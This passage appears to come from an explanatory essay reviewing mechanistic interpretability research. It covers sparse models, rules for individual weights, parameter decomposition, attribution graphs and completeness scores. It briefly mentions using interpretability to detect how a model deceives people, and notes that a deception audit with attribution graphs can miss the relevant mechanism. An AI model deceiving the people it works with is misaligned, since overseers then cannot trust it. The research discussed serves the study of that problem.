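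Gao and colleagues used a model's circuit for closing lists to predict a mistake. The model must end a nested list with "]]" and a simple list with "]". It counts open brackets by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far, and writes "]]" if the average is above a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly write "]]". Two among 40 tokens would give 0.05, and it would wrongly write "]". The model did start to fail on long lists, as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a good score on the inputs used to find it.

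Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They have not managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. A model with a trillion parameters has tens of thousands of times as many. They conclude that fully interpreting the most capable models this way is infeasible.

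They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. This is an early result for two simple tasks in a four-layer model.

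### Explaining individual weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights have a simple description that holds across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. According to one such rule, the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

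To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this restored at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely, and if keeping the weight only where the rule did *not* apply restored no more than 25%. A rule could apply to at most half of all positions, because otherwise the rule "always" would pass.

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models reliably passed. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, and 1.5% and 0.4% for two ordinary models. Testing on new text made the clearest difference in Pythia 70M, the model with the lowest figure, where 12% of the weights had passed on the text that the language model used to write the rules.

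The figures for the sparse models depend heavily on which weights we count. About 99% of the weights in the OpenAI model are zero, and these need no explanation because they do nothing. If 15% of the remaining weights have a good rule, then more than 99% of all the weights are explained, but only 15% of those that have any effect.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. But 15% may be too low, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens. A weight that matters whenever a sentence is about a person would fail the test even though it has a simple description.

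In an ordinary network, single weights may be the wrong parts to describe. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find better ones by writing the network's weights as a sum of simpler components, chosen so that only a few of them matter on any given input. For example, suppose a layer turns two inputs into two outputs:

- first output = 3·x1 + x2
- second output = x1 + 3·x2

All four weights matter on almost every input, but we can split the layer into two components. One adds 2·(x1 + x2) to both outputs. The other adds x1 − x2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When the inputs are equal, only the first component has an effect, and when they are opposite, such as 1 and −1, only the second does. Saying that one component depends on the sum of the inputs and the other on their difference explains the layer better than listing its four weights.

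The components here add up exactly to the original weights, so the decomposition leaves out none of the parameters. That alone doesn't make it a good explanation, because we could split any matrix in infinitely many ways. Its value as an explanation depends on how few components the model uses on each input and on whether anyone can describe what they do. Ameisen and colleagues said in 2025 that such methods had shown initial success in small-scale settings. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also worry that the components may partly reflect the procedure used to find them.

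### What researchers now aim for

Ameisen and colleagues say the ultimate goal of circuits research is a description whose parts and connections are understandable and hold for every input. They acknowledge that attribution graphs fall short of this because each graph is valid only for its own prompt. They refer readers to a 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, for a fuller account of the aims of reverse engineering.

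Other researchers now aim for less than a complete explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it was shifting from ambitious reverse engineering towards "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for safety and using test tasks to check whether a method helps. Gao and colleagues still want complete explanations, and would like to build a series of sparse models with abilities up to those of GPT-3. But they suggest that researchers could save computation by "seeking to understand less", for instance by explaining only how a model deceives people or refuses requests.

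Even a more modest aim requires some coverage. Lindsey and colleagues say that if an auditor used attribution graphs to look for signs of deception and found none, this would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that the auditor had missed the relevant mechanism.

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the project more broadly in an AI Frontiers essay, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argue that large networks are complex systems that may not reduce to simple mechanisms, and that researchers should start from high-level patterns instead. Work on circuits has continued. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites the essay and proposes a new way to find circuits.

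Lindsey and colleagues defend working from the bottom up because researchers may not guess the right mechanism in advance. They had expected Haiku to write rhyming poems by choosing each rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the next line. Changing those features changed how that line ended. The researchers could have tested for this planning with simpler tools if they had already suspected it.

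The disagreement is mostly about where to direct effort. A team can reasonably give up on complete explanations because they take too many resources or because partial ones are useful enough, but neither reason implies that complete explanations are impossible.

### Gaps that shrink and gaps that might not

Some gaps in current explanations come from choices that researchers can change. Attribution graphs leave out the causes of attention patterns because Ameisen and colleagues held those patterns fixed. According to Gao and colleagues, later work in 2025 made progress by tracing which features cause a head to attend to a particular token, though the resulting circuits were usually not simple.

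Other gaps shrink as the explanation gets longer. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one graph that explains how a model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph, rather than from error terms or nodes the researchers removed to make the graph readable.

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness score |
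| --- | --- |
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Increasing the number of nodes from 27 to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while the last 99 nodes raise it by only 0.04. Lindsey and colleagues describe the same problem more generally, saying that an accurate description of the model's mechanisms apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found is the best candidate for a gap that better methods won't close, because it remained with both larger autoencoders and a better way of choosing features. But the error shrank when more features could be active, and the researchers could predict a small part of it from the features of earlier components. It is therefore evidence against one format for explanations, a short list of features that are added together.

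A gap of this kind can't show that an output has no causal explanation. A computer calculated an error term from known weights and activations, so the term has causes, even though the method doesn't trace them.

The gaps could still support the weaker claim that no explanation of a large model is both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. Gao and colleagues say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". There would be good evidence for this claim if, whatever method researchers used, the shortest description that predicts the effects of interventions to a given accuracy grew roughly in step with the size of the network. The nearest thing to such a measurement, OpenAI's comparison of sparse models of different sizes, suggests the opposite. At the same level of performance, models with more total parameters had smaller circuits.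 But those were small models doing simple tasks, and nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for a model like Haiku.
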